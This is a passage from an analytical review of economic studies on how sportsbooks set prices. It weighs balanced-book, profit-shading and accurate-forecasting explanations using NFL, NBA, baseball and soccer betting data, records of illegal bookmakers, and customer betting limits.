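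Paul and Weinbach (2011), in *NFL bettor biases and price setting*, found that betting against the public was profitable on NFL spreads but not on totals, which are bets on whether the two teams' combined score will be over or under a stated number. The public had a strong preference in both cases, for good teams on spreads and for high scores on totals. In the 2006 data from Sportsbook.com, about 63% of the money bet on the total was on the over for a game with an average total.

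These studies provide stronger evidence for unbalanced books than for profitable shading. Researchers have found unbalanced books almost everywhere they have looked, including in bets on who will win outright. In *Bettor Habits When Point Spreads and Money lines are Offered*, Paul, Weinbach and Wilson (2014) found that the favorite's share of such bets in the NFL was nearly the same as its share of spread bets on the same game. Whelan notes in *The Balanced Book Myth* that the betting shares now published by DraftKings, the second-largest American bookmaker, almost never balance. Profitable shading appears only in some sports, seasons and types of bet.

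An unbalanced book is strong but not conclusive evidence against the balancing account. Many of the studies count bets rather than dollars, so a few large bets could offset many small ones, though the dollar figures from Sportsbook.com and DraftKings make this unlikely. Bookmakers can also pass some of their risk on to other bookmakers, which would not show in their customers' bets. And a bookmaker who wants a balanced book may hesitate to move the spread far. Suppose that bettors back the favorite at a spread of three points, the bookmaker raises the spread to five to attract money to the underdog, and the favorite wins by four. Both groups win, and the bookmaker has to pay them all. Paul and Weinbach doubt that this risk explains many of the imbalances, because a bookmaker who often set spreads so badly would go out of business.

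It is less clear why bookmakers would exploit bettors in football but not in basketball, but Paul and Weinbach suggest that the reason is market size. Casual fans bet a great deal of money on NFL games, which can outweigh the bets of a few experts. NBA games attract less money, so informed bettors are a greater threat and an accurate spread is safer. With an accurate spread, the bookmaker earns the commission over a long season without having to manage each game. Paul and Weinbach add that bookmakers can refuse bets, or set lower limits for customers they suspect of being well informed, which protects a shaded price from those most likely to exploit it.

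### Whether the NFL bias lasted

The home underdog pattern disappeared, which suggests that bookmakers had not found a reliable way to profit from the public's dislike of home underdogs, since one would expect them to keep using it. *Home underdogs are no longer a good bet*, from the sports statistics blog Inpredictable, reports that home underdogs covered the spread in 53.5% of 1,121 games from 1989 to 2003 but in only 47.8% of 766 games from 2004 to 2012. If the true rate had stayed the same, a change this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

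Other researchers also found that the pattern had faded. *Bettor Biases and the 'Home-Underdog' Bias in the NFL* (Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, 2013) used newer data and got results that contradicted an earlier explanation, in which bettors underestimate how many points home underdogs will score. *Using the Home-Underdog Theory to Test the Efficiency* (Loutsch) tried several versions of the strategy on ten recent seasons and found none that was profitable every year, although five made money over the whole period.

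Kelly and Chen, in *Bettor biases and market efficiency in the NFL totals market*, report that from 2005 to 2011 the public still preferred visiting favorites, although betting on home underdogs was no longer profitable. Their own study of totals shows more clearly that bettors' preferences persisted after betting against them stopped being profitable. In games with a posted total of 47.5 or more, bets on the under won 59.7% of the time from 2001 to 2009 and 47.1% from 2010 to 2018. Scoring had risen, so Kelly and Chen also tried a higher cutoff of 51.5, but the under still won less than half the time. Between the two periods, the share of bets on the over hardly changed on average, and for the highest totals it increased.

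This is hard to reconcile with balancing, because a bookmaker who needed to balance bets from a public that still loved high scores would have had to keep the totals too high. Kelly and Chen conclude that bookmakers changed their pricing, which they attribute to stronger competition and to cheaper information that helps informed bettors find mispriced games. However, their data show the number of bets, not the amount staked, so large bets on the under might have helped balance the money. Even if their explanation is right, the more accurate prices may reflect better-informed customers rather than a change in the bookmakers' goal.

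The older evidence may also have overstated the bias. Researchers who try hundreds of betting strategies will find some that look profitable by luck, and they are more likely to publish those. To allow for this, Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, recommend treating a result as significant only if it is at least three standard errors from what chance would produce, instead of the usual two. They reviewed 628 tests of simple strategies from 46 papers and found no strategy that was significantly profitable by that standard.

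Some bias remains in their results. In 20 of the 22 tests of simply betting on underdogs, the bets won more than half the time, but usually not often enough to cover the commission. Of 45 tests of betting on home underdogs, 22 rejected an even chance by the usual standard and six by the stricter one, but the win rate fell below 50% in recent periods. Levitt's results for all favorites and for visiting favorites are each about 2.5 standard errors from an even chance. Levitt had a theoretical reason to expect them, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a strategy found by trial and error. But earlier researchers had reported the pattern in some of the same seasons, so the long record wasn't an entirely fresh test.

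### Baseball, hour by hour

Dmochowski's baseball study combines several kinds of data that earlier researchers lacked. DraftKings publishes the share of the money bet on each team, and Dmochowski collected these shares and the odds every hour for 1,139 Major League Baseball games between May 31 and August 28, 2026. The bets were on the run line, in which the favorite has to win by at least two runs and the odds vary with the strength of the teams.

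Home favorites drew 29.6 percentage points more of the money than their odds implied, and visiting favorites drew 24.5 points more. With an imbalance this large, each percentage point of shading in the odds would add about 1.35% of the total amount bet to the bookmaker's margin.

The estimated margin was nevertheless close to what a balanced book would have earned. It was 5.20% of the handle, compared with a hold of 4.39%, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.88% to 9.35%. The prices also looked accurate when Dmochowski compared them directly with the results. On average, the implied probability that the home team would cover was 0.48 points too high, with an interval from 2.42 points too low to 3.38 points too high. So DraftKings seems to have accepted large risks on individual games without earning a detectable reward for them. (The margin is an estimate because DraftKings publishes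 percentages and not amounts. Dmochowski had to give every game equal weight.)

The public's bets on losing teams did not appear to be a different source of profit after Dmochowski separated the games by which team was the favorite. Across all games, home teams attracted 56.4% of the money when they failed to cover and 50.6% when they covered, a highly significant difference of 5.8 points. Within the separate groups, the difference was −1.5 points for home favorites and 0.6 points for home underdogs, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

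The false correlation arose because home favorites attract more money than home underdogs and also cover less often. Dmochowski attributes part of this to favorites covering less often than their odds implied, but the run line could produce the same pattern even if every bet were priced correctly. A favorite that must win by at least two runs often has less than an even chance of covering, and its odds pay more to compensate. In one of Dmochowski's examples, a home favorite pays 1.5 for each unit staked, which implies a chance of about 40% before the commission is removed. Mixing such games with games in which the home team is the underdog makes popular teams look like bad bets.

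The hourly data also allow a test of balancing that doesn't depend on results. If a bookmaker is trying to balance the book, a rise in one team's share of the money should lead to worse odds on that team. Dmochowski found no such response over the following 12 hours. Bettors did respond slightly to the odds. When the home team's implied probability rose by one percentage point, its share of the money fell by about 0.2 points four hours later.

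The result counts against the idea that bookmakers balance the bets by reacting to every change in them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they act only when a potential loss becomes very large, because percentages don't show how much money is at risk. The 0.2 points can be read as the effect of the price only if the price change was effectively random after Dmochowski accounted for the game and recent changes in the betting. That might not hold if, for instance, news about an injury affected both the price and the bets.

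If the public really responds so weakly to prices, a bookmaker in Levitt's model has a strong reason to shade. Making the favorite more expensive would drive away few of its supporters, so the most profitable price would be far from the accurate one. DraftKings may show no obvious shading because informed bettors or rival bookmakers would make it too costly, or because the company simply prices by forecasting. We can't tell which from the public's betting shares, and a response measured over a few hours may understate how bettors would react to a lasting change.

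### How many games a test needs

Researchers can detect an unbalanced book with far fewer games than they need to detect shading. In the NBA data, the favorite's share of the bets had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so 256 games are enough to estimate the average share to within about 1.5 points. An even-chance bet either wins or loses, so its result has a standard deviation of 50 points. With that much variation, 256 games are enough to estimate the win rate only to within about 6 points, which is nearly twice the largest shading in Levitt's long record.

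The chance that a test will detect a bias that really exists is called its statistical power. The number of even-chance bets needed to detect a bias of size d with 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors by which the win rate must differ from 50% to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.84 is the number of additional standard errors needed for 80% of samples to pass that threshold, and 0.25 is the variance of an even-chance bet. For a bias of two percentage points, d is 0.02 and n is 4,900 bets, or about 19 NFL seasons of 256 games. A stricter threshold of three standard errors would require about 9,200 bets, or 36 seasons. Halving the bias quadruples the required number of bets and seasons.

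Even Levitt's long record was barely adequate by this measure. Favorites covered the spread in 48.2% of its games, 1.8 percentage points below an even chance. Detecting a bias of that size with 80% power takes about 6,000 games, so Levitt's 4,793 gave about 70% power. Four seasons of simulated profits, or one season of betting against the public, give much less power.

The lack of statistical power also weakens the contrast between football and basketball. Underdogs covered in 50.7% of the NBA games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49.0% to 52.3%, which includes Levitt's figure of 51.8% for NFL underdogs. NBA bookmakers may therefore have shaded against favorites as much as NFL bookmakers did over the longer period, without Paul and Weinbach being able to detect it. Their explanation based on market size could still be right, but the difference it explains might be partly due to chance.

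Dmochowski calculates how much shading could go undetected in the baseball data. If DraftKings shaded every price against the team the public preferred, the top of the margin's confidence interval would correspond to shading of 3.7 points. In Dmochowski's simulations, a test on the margin detected shading of 5 points 88% of the time. The same figures imply that it would detect shading of 1.8 points only about 20% of the time.

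The test also depends on which prices are wrong. When Dmochowski simulated 5-point errors unrelated to the public's lean, the test detected them 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. A bookmaker's margin can therefore look normal even if many of its prices are poor, as long as the public doesn't favor the overpriced side.

The upper bound of 3.7 points does not rule out any of the effects in Levitt's long record, including the 3.3 points by which visiting favorites fell short of an even chance. Shading of 1.8 points would have raised the expected margin in Dmochowski's games from 4.39% to about 6.8%, which is well within the confidence interval. With about 2,430 regular-season baseball games a year, detecting shading of that size with 80% power would take roughly three full seasons of the same data.

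## Evidence from bookmakers' records and price changes

Unlike published betting percentages, a bookmaker's private records can show how many dollars it stands to lose, whether it has passed on some of the risk, and whether every customer got the same price. Strumpf found such records in criminal cases. Between 1995 and 2000, the District Attorney's office in Brooklyn arrested several illegal bookmakers and made their records available after the cases ended. The FBI released records on one more, in Newark, in response to a freedom of information request. The six businesses had between 15 and about 500 bettors each.

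The most useful records came from a large operation with 280 active bettors. Over 22 days of betting in the summer of 1995, they placed 10,252 bets worth $11.5 million, almost all on baseball. This bookmaker recorded the minute of each bet, so Strumpf could compare each price with the Las Vegas price at that moment.

### How much exposure moved the price

The bookmaker subscribed to a service that relayed Las Vegas odds as they changed. To measure how closely it followed them, Strumpf fitted the line

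price = α + β × Las Vegas price + error

with both prices expressed as probabilities. A bookmaker that simply copied Las Vegas would have an α of 0 and a β of 1. The estimates were 0.013 and 0.979, so when Las Vegas priced a team at 0.50, this bookmaker typically charged about 0.5025. The Las Vegas price accounted for 91% of the variation. When Strumpf gave each bettor a separate constant, the figure rose to 98%, which means that most of the remaining differences depended on who was betting.

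In another version, Strumpf added the amount the bookmaker already stood to lose on the team, the time left before the game, the size of the bet, and the bettor's debts and habits. Under the balancing account, the bookmaker's potential loss should affect the price a great deal. But when the bookmaker stood to lose $25,000 if a team won, as it did for about a sixth of the bets, it raised that team's price by only 0.004, for example from 0.520 to 0.524. The largest position in the data was about $62,000, for which the same estimate implies a rise of about 0.01.

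The bookmaker may have had little room to move its prices further from those in Las Vegas, because some of its customers could also bet there and placed large bets whenever the two prices drifted apart. Twice, this left the bookmaker with too many bets on the team it had just made cheaper. The regression also holds the Las Vegas price fixed, so the estimate of 0.004 would exclude any effects of Las Vegas bookmakers balancing their own books that the New York bookmaker picked up by copying their prices.

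The daily results are stronger evidence that the book was unbalanced. The bookmaker took about $520,000 in bets a day and often won or lost around $100,000. It won $163,000 on its best day and lost $104,000 on its worst. With a balanced book and a commission of 2% to 3%, it would have earned between $10,000 and $16,000 on a typical day, whoever won.

### Why declining a hedge is evidence

A bookmaker can reduce its risk without changing its prices by making a "layoff" bet with another bookmaker. Suppose it has taken ten more bets on the Giants than on the Eagles, each risking 110 to win 100. On those ten extra bets, it will lose 1,000 if the Giants cover the spread and gain 1,100 if they don't. If it places the same ten bets on the Giants elsewhere, it cancels both amounts but gives up the 50 it would have earned on average.

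The large bookmaker never placed layoff bets. An unbalanced book could mean that its customers were hard to predict, or that it couldn't move its price without attracting bettors from Las Vegas, but neither problem would have stopped it from placing a layoff bet. A bookmaker that mainly wanted to earn the same amount whoever won would have paid for the hedge, while one that cared only about average profit would have refused it.

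The strength of the evidence from this refusal depends on how much hedging would have cost. Strumpf estimates that using layoff bets to reduce the standard deviation of annual profit by one dollar would have cost about 80 cents of expected annual profit. For a single game, the same formula gives a cost of just over one cent per dollar. The cost is higher over a year because commissions add up game by game, while wins and losses partly cancel. The cost per dollar grows with the square root of the number of games, which Strumpf assumed to be 4,500 a year.

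Strumpf calls the hedge inexpensive and concludes, perhaps too strongly, that the bookmaker was roughly neutral toward risk. In Strumpf's comparison data on American stocks and bonds, investors earned about 46 cents of extra return for each extra dollar of standard deviation. An investor satisfied with that return would also refuse to pay 80 cents to avoid a dollar of risk. The bookmaker's refusal to hedge therefore rules out balancing as an overriding aim, but not an ordinary dislike of risk. It also doesn't show whether the bookmaker priced bets accurately or shaded the prices, since both leave the bookmaker exposed.

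The smaller bookmakers did hedge, although only in part:

| Bookmaker | Average bets per day | Price variation explained by Las Vegas | Layoff bets | Standard deviation of weekly revenue (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $521,000 | 91% | None | $240,000 |
| Medium | $68,000 | 95% | One in a week | $28,400 |
| Small | $18,500 | 99.9% | About every other day | $5,300 |

The small bookmaker hedged to limit its exposure, but its prices were almost identical to those in Las Vegas, so no one could have detected the hedging from prices alone. Even with the hedging, it carried about 60% as much risk as the large bookmaker, relative to the size of its daily business.

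All of these bookmakers had drawn the attention of the police, so they may not be typical. People who run illegal businesses may be unusually comfortable with risk, and those who get caught may be less careful than the rest. Strumpf replies that tips to the police often come from customers who have lost heavily, so the arrested bookmakers could equally be the more successful ones. He adds that former bookmakers who wrote about the business described similar practices. The samples also cover short periods, only a week for the medium bookmaker.

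Several of the bookmakers reportedly had ties to organized crime. If someone higher up had pooled their losses, an unhedged book would have been less risky than it looked. Strumpf found evidence against such pooling in the data, and treats each bookmaker as bearing its own profits and losses. The bookmakers kept these records to run their businesses, not to persuade anyone, which is an advantage over interviews.

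### Prices that depend on the customer

The large bookmaker shaded its prices only for certain bettors. Bettors phoned in and gave a user name before hearing the day's prices, so the bookmaker could tailor prices to each caller. Strumpf measured loyalty by how consistently each bettor backed, or bet against, the same teams. Fully loyal bettors paid 0.024 more than bettors with no such pattern. For a team with a 52% chance, a price of 0.544 instead of 0.520 costs the bettor about 4.4 cents per dollar staked. Among loyal bettors who placed 100 bets over the period, the premium was 0.036, perhaps because the bookmaker had more chances to learn their habits.

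About a quarter of the bettors were Yankees loyalists, meaning that they backed the team in at least 90% of their bets on its games. Strumpf estimates that they were willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar to bet on the Yankees, almost twice the usual commission on baseball. The estimate assumes that Las Vegas prices reflected the true chances and that the bookmaker charged loyalists the most they would pay.

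The policy works only if the bookmaker knows which side the caller will take. A high price on the Yankees means a low price on their opponents, and a caller willing to bet on either team would choose the opponents. So the bookmaker charged most people close to the Las Vegas price. Few bettors paid a premium, and their bets were usually small, so the policy added only about 0.3 percentage points to revenue per bet, compared with the commission of 2% to 3%.

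An auditor who looked up one public price would miss this kind of shading. A bookmaker might quote an ordinary caller an accurate price of 0.520 for the Yankees while quoting a loyal fan 0.544. Averaging many quotes wouldn't help much, because the few high ones would barely move the average. The auditor would need a paired-audience test, which compares the predictions given to two audiences about the same question. Strumpf did something similar by comparing bets that different customers placed on the same game at the same time. Most pairs had different prices, but only customers with strong team loyalties consistently paid more.

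The loyal bettors received good prices less often than bad ones. If customers had differed only in whether they shopped around, those who took whatever the bookmaker offered should have received good and bad prices equally often. A recording from another of the six bookmakers also supports the interpretation. In it, one clerk tells another that the boss is charging a regular Knicks bettor four extra points, while a well-informed customer always gets the Las Vegas line.

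The small bookmaker in the table charged everyone the same, but set its spreads about one point against New York teams. An outsider could have detected this by comparing its spreads with those in Las Vegas. The two businesses served similar fans, but the one that knew more about its customers left less evidence in its ordinary prices.

### What price changes add

Regulated bookmakers seldom disclose records like these, but their prices are public from the moment betting opens until the game starts. The accuracy of these prices can be tested without knowing the bookmaker's objective. If a price is the best estimate from the information available, its next change should be unpredictable. If a price instead falls by half a point on average in the hour after each two-point rise, a better forecaster would have raised it by only a point and a half.

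*Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* (Simon, 2024) examines prices for 3,681 Major League Baseball games at four sportsbooks. The prices were mostly reliable forecasts, but they tended to overreact, so a change in one direction made a later change in the other direction more likely. Some simple betting strategies would have made a significant profit. For weekend day games, the price at the start was a significantly worse forecast than the price 90 minutes earlier.

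Older data show a similar pattern. Bouchard (2019) studied more than 88,000 baseball games from 1977 to 2018 and found that larger changes between opening and closing prices were less accurate on average. According to an article from the Becker Friedman Institute, research by the economist Tobias Moskowitz found that bettors chase past returns and push prices up after betting opens. The rise reverses by the end of the game and is unrelated to the result.

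These findings are evidence against the idea that every price is the best possible forecast, but they are consistent with several objectives. A bookmaker may overreact to injury news while trying to be accurate. It may raise the price of a popular team to limit its liability, then lower it when informed bettors take the other side. Or it may charge more because it expects casual bettors to pay more. The weekend result suggests that casual fans affect prices, since they probably bet more on those games, but they could do so in any of these ways.

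Knowing how the money moved would help, but it can also mislead, because a bookmaker trying to be accurate also learns from the bets. Chicago Booth's *How Bookies Can Outwit Smart Bettors* describes a model by John Birge and colleagues in which the bookmaker learns by watching the difference between the number of bets for and against a team. A bookmaker trying to balance its book would watch the same difference.

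In the model, an accurate bookmaker also has a reason to react slowly. An informed bettor could place a few small bets on the wrong side, wait for the spread to move, and then bet heavily on the right side. To prevent this, the bookmaker moves the spread so gradually that the bluff costs more in commission than it gains. A price that barely responds to the money bet, as in Dmochowski's hourly data, can therefore also come from a bookmaker trying to be accurate.

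### What bookmakers say and disclose

People in the business have described its aims in conflicting ways. In a 1998 guide for legal bookmakers, cited by Strumpf, industry insiders wrote that bookmakers try to eliminate risk and live on the commission. But Tadgh Hegarty, a co-author of Whelan's with long experience as a bookmaker, told Whelan that the goal was the highest average profit over all bets and that risk on single events was part of the job. Whelan also quotes Jay Kornegay, who ran the Westgate Superbook in Las Vegas for many years and called the idea that bookmakers balance the bets on every game "a little urban legend". Kornegay doubted that any game that day was balanced.

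Kornegay also said "In a perfect world, yeah", which suggests that a balanced book would be welcome if it were easy to get. The rest of what Kornegay said describes practice, which is easier to check than a preference, and DraftKings' published betting shares support it. Few of the splits are close to even in the six baseball markets that Whelan gives as typical examples.

Whelan doubts that shading prices against the public is a good way to make money, arguing that DraftKings wouldn't publish the splits if they could help customers beat it. If DraftKings overpriced popular teams, the splits would show customers which bets to avoid. But customers could profit from this only if the shading were large enough to cover the commission. In the earlier example of a profit-maximizing spread, someone who always bet against the public won 52% of the time and still lost money, so a bookmaker that shaded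 by that amount could safely publish its splits. Whelan's argument therefore applies only to large shading. Sportsbook.com also published its betting percentages in 2006, when betting against the public paid well.

Company filings confirm that large legal bookmakers carry risk on results, which they would not do if their books were perfectly balanced. In February, DraftKings (2026) forecast revenue of $6.5 billion to $6.9 billion for 2026, a range that excluded possible variance from sports results. Flutter Entertainment, which owns the American bookmaker FanDuel, reported a net revenue margin of 8.9% for its US sportsbook in the last quarter of 2025. Sports results alone added 3.1 percentage points to that margin compared with a year earlier.

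These companies have a reason to blame a bad quarter on luck, because that looks better to investors. Their figures also include parlays, which are hard to balance because each customer chooses a different combination. Heavy losses when several favorites win on the same day could therefore come mainly from parlays, which would make them weak evidence of how a company prices an ordinary spread bet.

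A bookmaker that wins too much may also lose later business. According to MarketBeat's *Flutter Entertainment Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, managers said that unusually high margins on NFL games had reduced customers' later betting. A bookmaker that wants customers to return would then have a reason to shade its prices less than would maximize profit on a single game. Its prices would look more accurate even though it was responding to its audience.

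### Limiting customers instead of changing prices

Bookmakers can also manage exposure by deciding who may bet and how much. If the underdog has a 54% chance of covering the spread, a well-informed customer who stakes $1,000 on it at the usual odds costs the bookmaker about $31 on average. The bookmaker could correct the spread, or it could limit this customer to $10, which would reduce the expected cost to 31 cents. If it chooses the limit, the published spread stays wrong, and the limit can't be detected from the price.

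The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes a staff analysis of data from the state's licensed bookmakers. For each account, the analysis uses the stake factor, which is the customer's maximum bet relative to the default, and the closing line value, which shows whether the customer tends to get better odds than those available when betting closes. Customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have lower limits, and those who didn't were more likely to have higher ones.

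Only 0.64% of accounts had lowered limits in December 2024, but about 70% of those could bet less than a quarter of the default amount, and 12.7% could bet less than 1% of it. Six months later, most customers' limits hadn't changed, even where their closing line value had changed substantially. The bookmakers supplied the data voluntarily, and the staff note that other factors probably affect limits too. The share of accounts could understate how much betting money the limits affect, since skilled bettors may want to stake far more than the average customer.

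British bookmakers appear to be restricting more of their customers. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, asked some of the largest online bookmakers for data on nearly 15 million active accounts. The bookmakers had restricted 4.31% of these accounts in some way during the previous year, according to the law firm Wiggin. SBC News (2025) reports that stake limits applied to 2.68% of active accounts. About 59% of the stake-limited accounts were held to less than a tenth of the normal maximum, according to figures in SoloAzar's *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*. The regulator accepts the practice because, it says, firms may "act in their commercial interests and manage liabilities".

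Bookmakers use closing odds to identify skilled customers, which suggests that they regard those odds as a good estimate of the true chances. This is consistent with accurate pricing, at least by the time betting closes. But betting limits also protect shaded prices, as Paul and Weinbach point out.

The reasons bookmakers give for limiting customers don't settle whether a price was a mistake or deliberately shaded. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that Massachusetts approved a rule, effective June 2026, requiring bookmakers to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them. One FanDuel notice cited "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing", according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. A customer who exploits a pricing inefficiency may have found an honest mistake, a price that was slow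 to reflect news, or deliberate shading.

Limits also affect the betting percentages that researchers use to measure the public's lean. Suppose casual bettors stake $80,000 on the favorite and $20,000 on the underdog, and informed bettors want to stake another $40,000 on the underdog. Without limits, 57% of the money would be on the favorite. If the bookmaker limits the informed bettors to $4,000, the favorite's share is 77%. The large lean toward favorites at DraftKings may therefore partly reflect which customers the company allows to bet freely.

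## Evidence from popular teams and separate betting markets

Betting percentages partly reflect which customers a bookmaker accepts, so some economists have used a test that doesn't need those percentages. They look for a factor that changes what people want to bet on without changing who is likely to win, and check whether the price moves with it. A bookmaker that balances its book or exploits its customers would adjust its prices for this factor, while one that cares only about accuracy would ignore it.

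A team's number of fans is the obvious candidate, because fans like to back their own side and a supporter betting from home doesn't help the team score. But teams with many fans also tend to be rich and good.

### Better odds for big clubs, worse spreads for popular teams

Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, studied 1,510 matches in Spain's top soccer league between 2001 and 2005. Nobody knows how many people support each club, so they measured relative support by the difference between the two clubs' average home attendance in the previous season. They estimated a team's chance of winning from the probability implied by its odds, whether it was at home, and the difference in attendance. If the odds are accurate, attendance should add nothing to the estimate.

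They estimated that each extra thousand spectators raised a team's chance of winning by 0.21 percentage points beyond what the odds and home advantage predicted. A club with 30,000 more spectators than its opponent would win about 6 percentage points more often than predicted, so its backers got relatively good odds. In 907 Scottish matches, the effect per thousand spectators was more than twice as large.

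In the following Spanish season, backing every club with an attendance advantage of more than 10,000 still lost 8.9% of stakes, and raising the threshold to 20,000 cut the loss to 2.3%. Forrest and Simmons compare these figures with a 16% loss from random betting, although the average overround of 13.8% implies a loss nearer 12%. Even the larger group had only 112 bets, so luck could explain the smaller losses. Big clubs are also usually favorites, and soccer bettors tend to lose less on favorites.

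Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2011) found a bias in the same direction in a much larger sample of over 16,000 English matches. Odds on popular clubs were more favorable, especially on weekends, when more casual bettors take part.

American basketball seemed to show the opposite. Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in National Basketball Association Betting*, studied more than 32,000 games from 1981 to 2012. They measured a team's popularity by how full its arena was in the previous season and, separately, by its share of fan votes for the all-star game. Among teams with similar winning records, bookmakers made popular home teams bigger favorites, by a fraction of a point. A larger handicap makes a bet on the favorite harder to win, so bookmakers appeared to be charging fans more.

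### Why one motive can raise or lower a price

Both results are compatible with a bookmaker that only wants to make money. In Levitt's model, the total amount bet on a game is fixed, and bettors who dislike the price of one team switch to the other. An earlier model by Tim Kuypers has the same feature. Six of its ten bettors are Manchester United fans, who will back United at poor odds but switch to Liverpool if the odds get too poor. The bookmaker gains by offering these fans poor odds on United.

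Forrest and Simmons think fans who dislike the odds on their own team are about as likely to bet on its opponent as United fans are to buy Liverpool shirts because United shirts have become too expensive. These fans will more likely bet less or use another bookmaker. If enough of them do, the bookmaker may earn more by offering them better odds.

Hegarty and Whelan give a formula for a monopoly bookmaker whose customers each consider only one side. For an outcome with probability p, the most profitable decimal odds are

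(ε / (1 + ε)) × (1 − μ) / p

where μ is the cost of handling each unit staked, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which betting on that outcome grows when its odds improve by 1%. Suppose that two teams each have an even chance, there is no draw, and costs are zero. Fair odds are then 2.00. If the elasticity is 19 for bets on the less popular team, its odds are 1.90. The odds on the popular team depend on how sensitive its fans are to price:

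| Elasticity of fans' demand | Odds on popular team | Odds on opponent | Implied probability of popular team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 51.4% |
| 19 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 50.0% |
| 39 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 49.4% |

The bookmaker has the same motive and the same knowledge of the teams in every row. It gives bad odds to loyal fans who hardly look at the price and good odds to fans who shop around. In the middle row, the bookmaker prices entirely by audience response, but the implied probability is exactly right.

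Competition can make implied probabilities accurate regardless of how fans behave, because a rival would undercut any bookmaker that overcharged them. In Hegarty and Whelan's model of a fully competitive market, the odds on every outcome are the fair odds reduced by the same percentage to cover costs and normal profit, however many fans each team has.

Forrest and Simmons attribute the worse prices that American studies found on popular teams to weak competition among bookmakers. Almost all Las Vegas bookmakers used the same agency to set their odds, and customers of illegal bookmakers had few alternatives they could trust, while European bettors could compare many bookmakers on a website. The explanation requires European competition to be incomplete, because full competition would have given both clubs' backers the same small margin, below the 13.8% overround. Franck and colleagues suggest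 that bookmakers offer popular clubs' fans a discount to win loyal customers. This would also be pricing by audience response, but the bookmakers would benefit later.

So the direction of a popularity effect is weak evidence of motive. Any such effect is evidence against accurate pricing only if popularity doesn't help predict winning after controlling for the factors the researchers measured.

### When popularity stands for strength

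That condition is doubtful, and its failure could produce both the Spanish and the American results. If Spanish bookmakers relied too much on recent form and underestimated rich clubs' ability to recover from a bad run, popular clubs would win more often than their odds implied, even if the bookmakers never thought about fans. Forrest and Simmons raise this possibility but consider it less likely than a response to fans, because earlier research found that soccer odds were at least as accurate as a sophisticated statistical model. However, odds can be accurate overall and still contain a small error about big clubs.

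In basketball, bookmakers may have had information that the researchers' model lacked. A popular team may be better than its winning record suggests, for instance because a star player has returned from injury. A bookmaker that noticed this would correctly set a larger handicap.

The basketball betting results fit this reading better than they fit shading. If bookmakers had set the spread too high for popular home teams, those teams should have covered less than half the time. Half a point of pure shading would lower the rate by about 1.7 percentage points, assuming final margins vary around the spread with a standard deviation of 12 points. Bets on the home team won 51.4% of the time in 4,630 games where it had a large advantage in the arena measure, and 50.8% of the time when the all-star measure was used instead. A fuller arena slightly raised the chance of covering, which is the same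 direction of effect that Forrest and Simmons found in Spain.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Forrest and Simmons asked whether popular teams do better than their price implies, while the American result depends mainly on whether popular teams have a higher price than their record implies. The basketball paper's wording also changed between versions, as Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing (2013), a version from five years earlier, described the spreads on popular teams' games as "favorable". Both versions conclude that bookmakers shade to increase profit, but neither found that popular teams' backers lost more often.

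Feddersen and colleagues tried to control for strength by giving each team a separate constant in each season. But the previous season's arena attendance also has only one value for each team in each season, so these constants should absorb most of its effect along with that of strength. It is hard to tell what variation is left for estimating the effect of popularity. Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing later acknowledged in *Casual bettors and sentiment bias in NBA and NFL betting* (2020) that it is unclear how common this bias is among bettors in many sports.

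A better design changes the audience while keeping the teams the same. The weekend effect in England comes close to such a test. If bookmakers simply underestimated big clubs, we would expect them to do so midweek as well as at weekends. Midweek matches might differ in other ways, such as how many tired players a club rests, but this is a narrower concern than the general link between popularity and strength.

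Odds on national teams can also be compared across countries. A team is equally strong whichever country's bookmaker sets the odds, so a gap between two bookmakers' odds on the same match can't be due to the team's strength unless one bookmaker knows something the other doesn't. Braun and Kvasnicka (2013), in *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior*, examined online odds from 12 countries on qualifying matches for the 2008 European Championship. They found systematic biases in how bookmakers priced their own country's team, which they attribute to bettors' optimism and loyalty. A domestic bookmaker might share its customers' optimism, so these biases don't prove that the mispricing was deliberate.

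### Accurate prices in a lopsided market

Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016) found that bettors strongly preferred one side of a bet, but found no sign of this preference in the prices. They studied bets on whether a soccer match will have three or more goals. This happens in roughly half of matches, but bettors staked over 80% of their money on it. Across nearly 4,500 matches, the returns showed no systematic bias against these bettors.

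A bookmaker that could shade this price without losing customers would have a strong reason to do so. If 80% of the money is on an outcome with an even chance, the lean is 30 percentage points. Under ordinary spread-bet terms, Dmochowski's formula implies that each point of shading would add about 1.1 points to the margin. A bookmaker trying to balance its book would also have to raise the price of the over substantially.

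The bookmakers did neither, and their prices and betting volumes were almost exactly what accurate pricing would produce. Flepp and colleagues nevertheless attribute the result to price transparency. Bettors can easily compare odds on a simple bet with two outcomes, so a bookmaker that overcharged for the popular side would lose their business. On this explanation, bookmakers aim to maximize profit and price accurately because competition makes that the most profitable choice.

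Accurate prices therefore don't show that a bookmaker has an accuracy objective. The same bookmaker might shade its prices as soon as customers had fewer alternatives. Data from more matches wouldn't reveal this, because the two objectives lead to the same prices in a sufficiently competitive market. An auditor would have to examine a market where competition is weaker.

### Two markets for the same match

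Soccer provides such a place because bookmakers sell two kinds of bet on the result. In the ordinary market, customers bet on a home win, a draw or an away win. In the Asian handicap market, one team starts with a goal deficit, often a fractional one. If the favorite starts half a goal down, a bet on it wins only if it wins the match, while a bet on the underdog wins if the underdog wins or draws.

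Hegarty and Whelan describe the handicap market as popular with professional gamblers, who place large bets with bookmakers that compete on odds and accept a small margin. European retail bookmakers dominate the ordinary market. They compete mainly through advertising and promotions, and they limit or ban customers who seem to be looking for the best odds.

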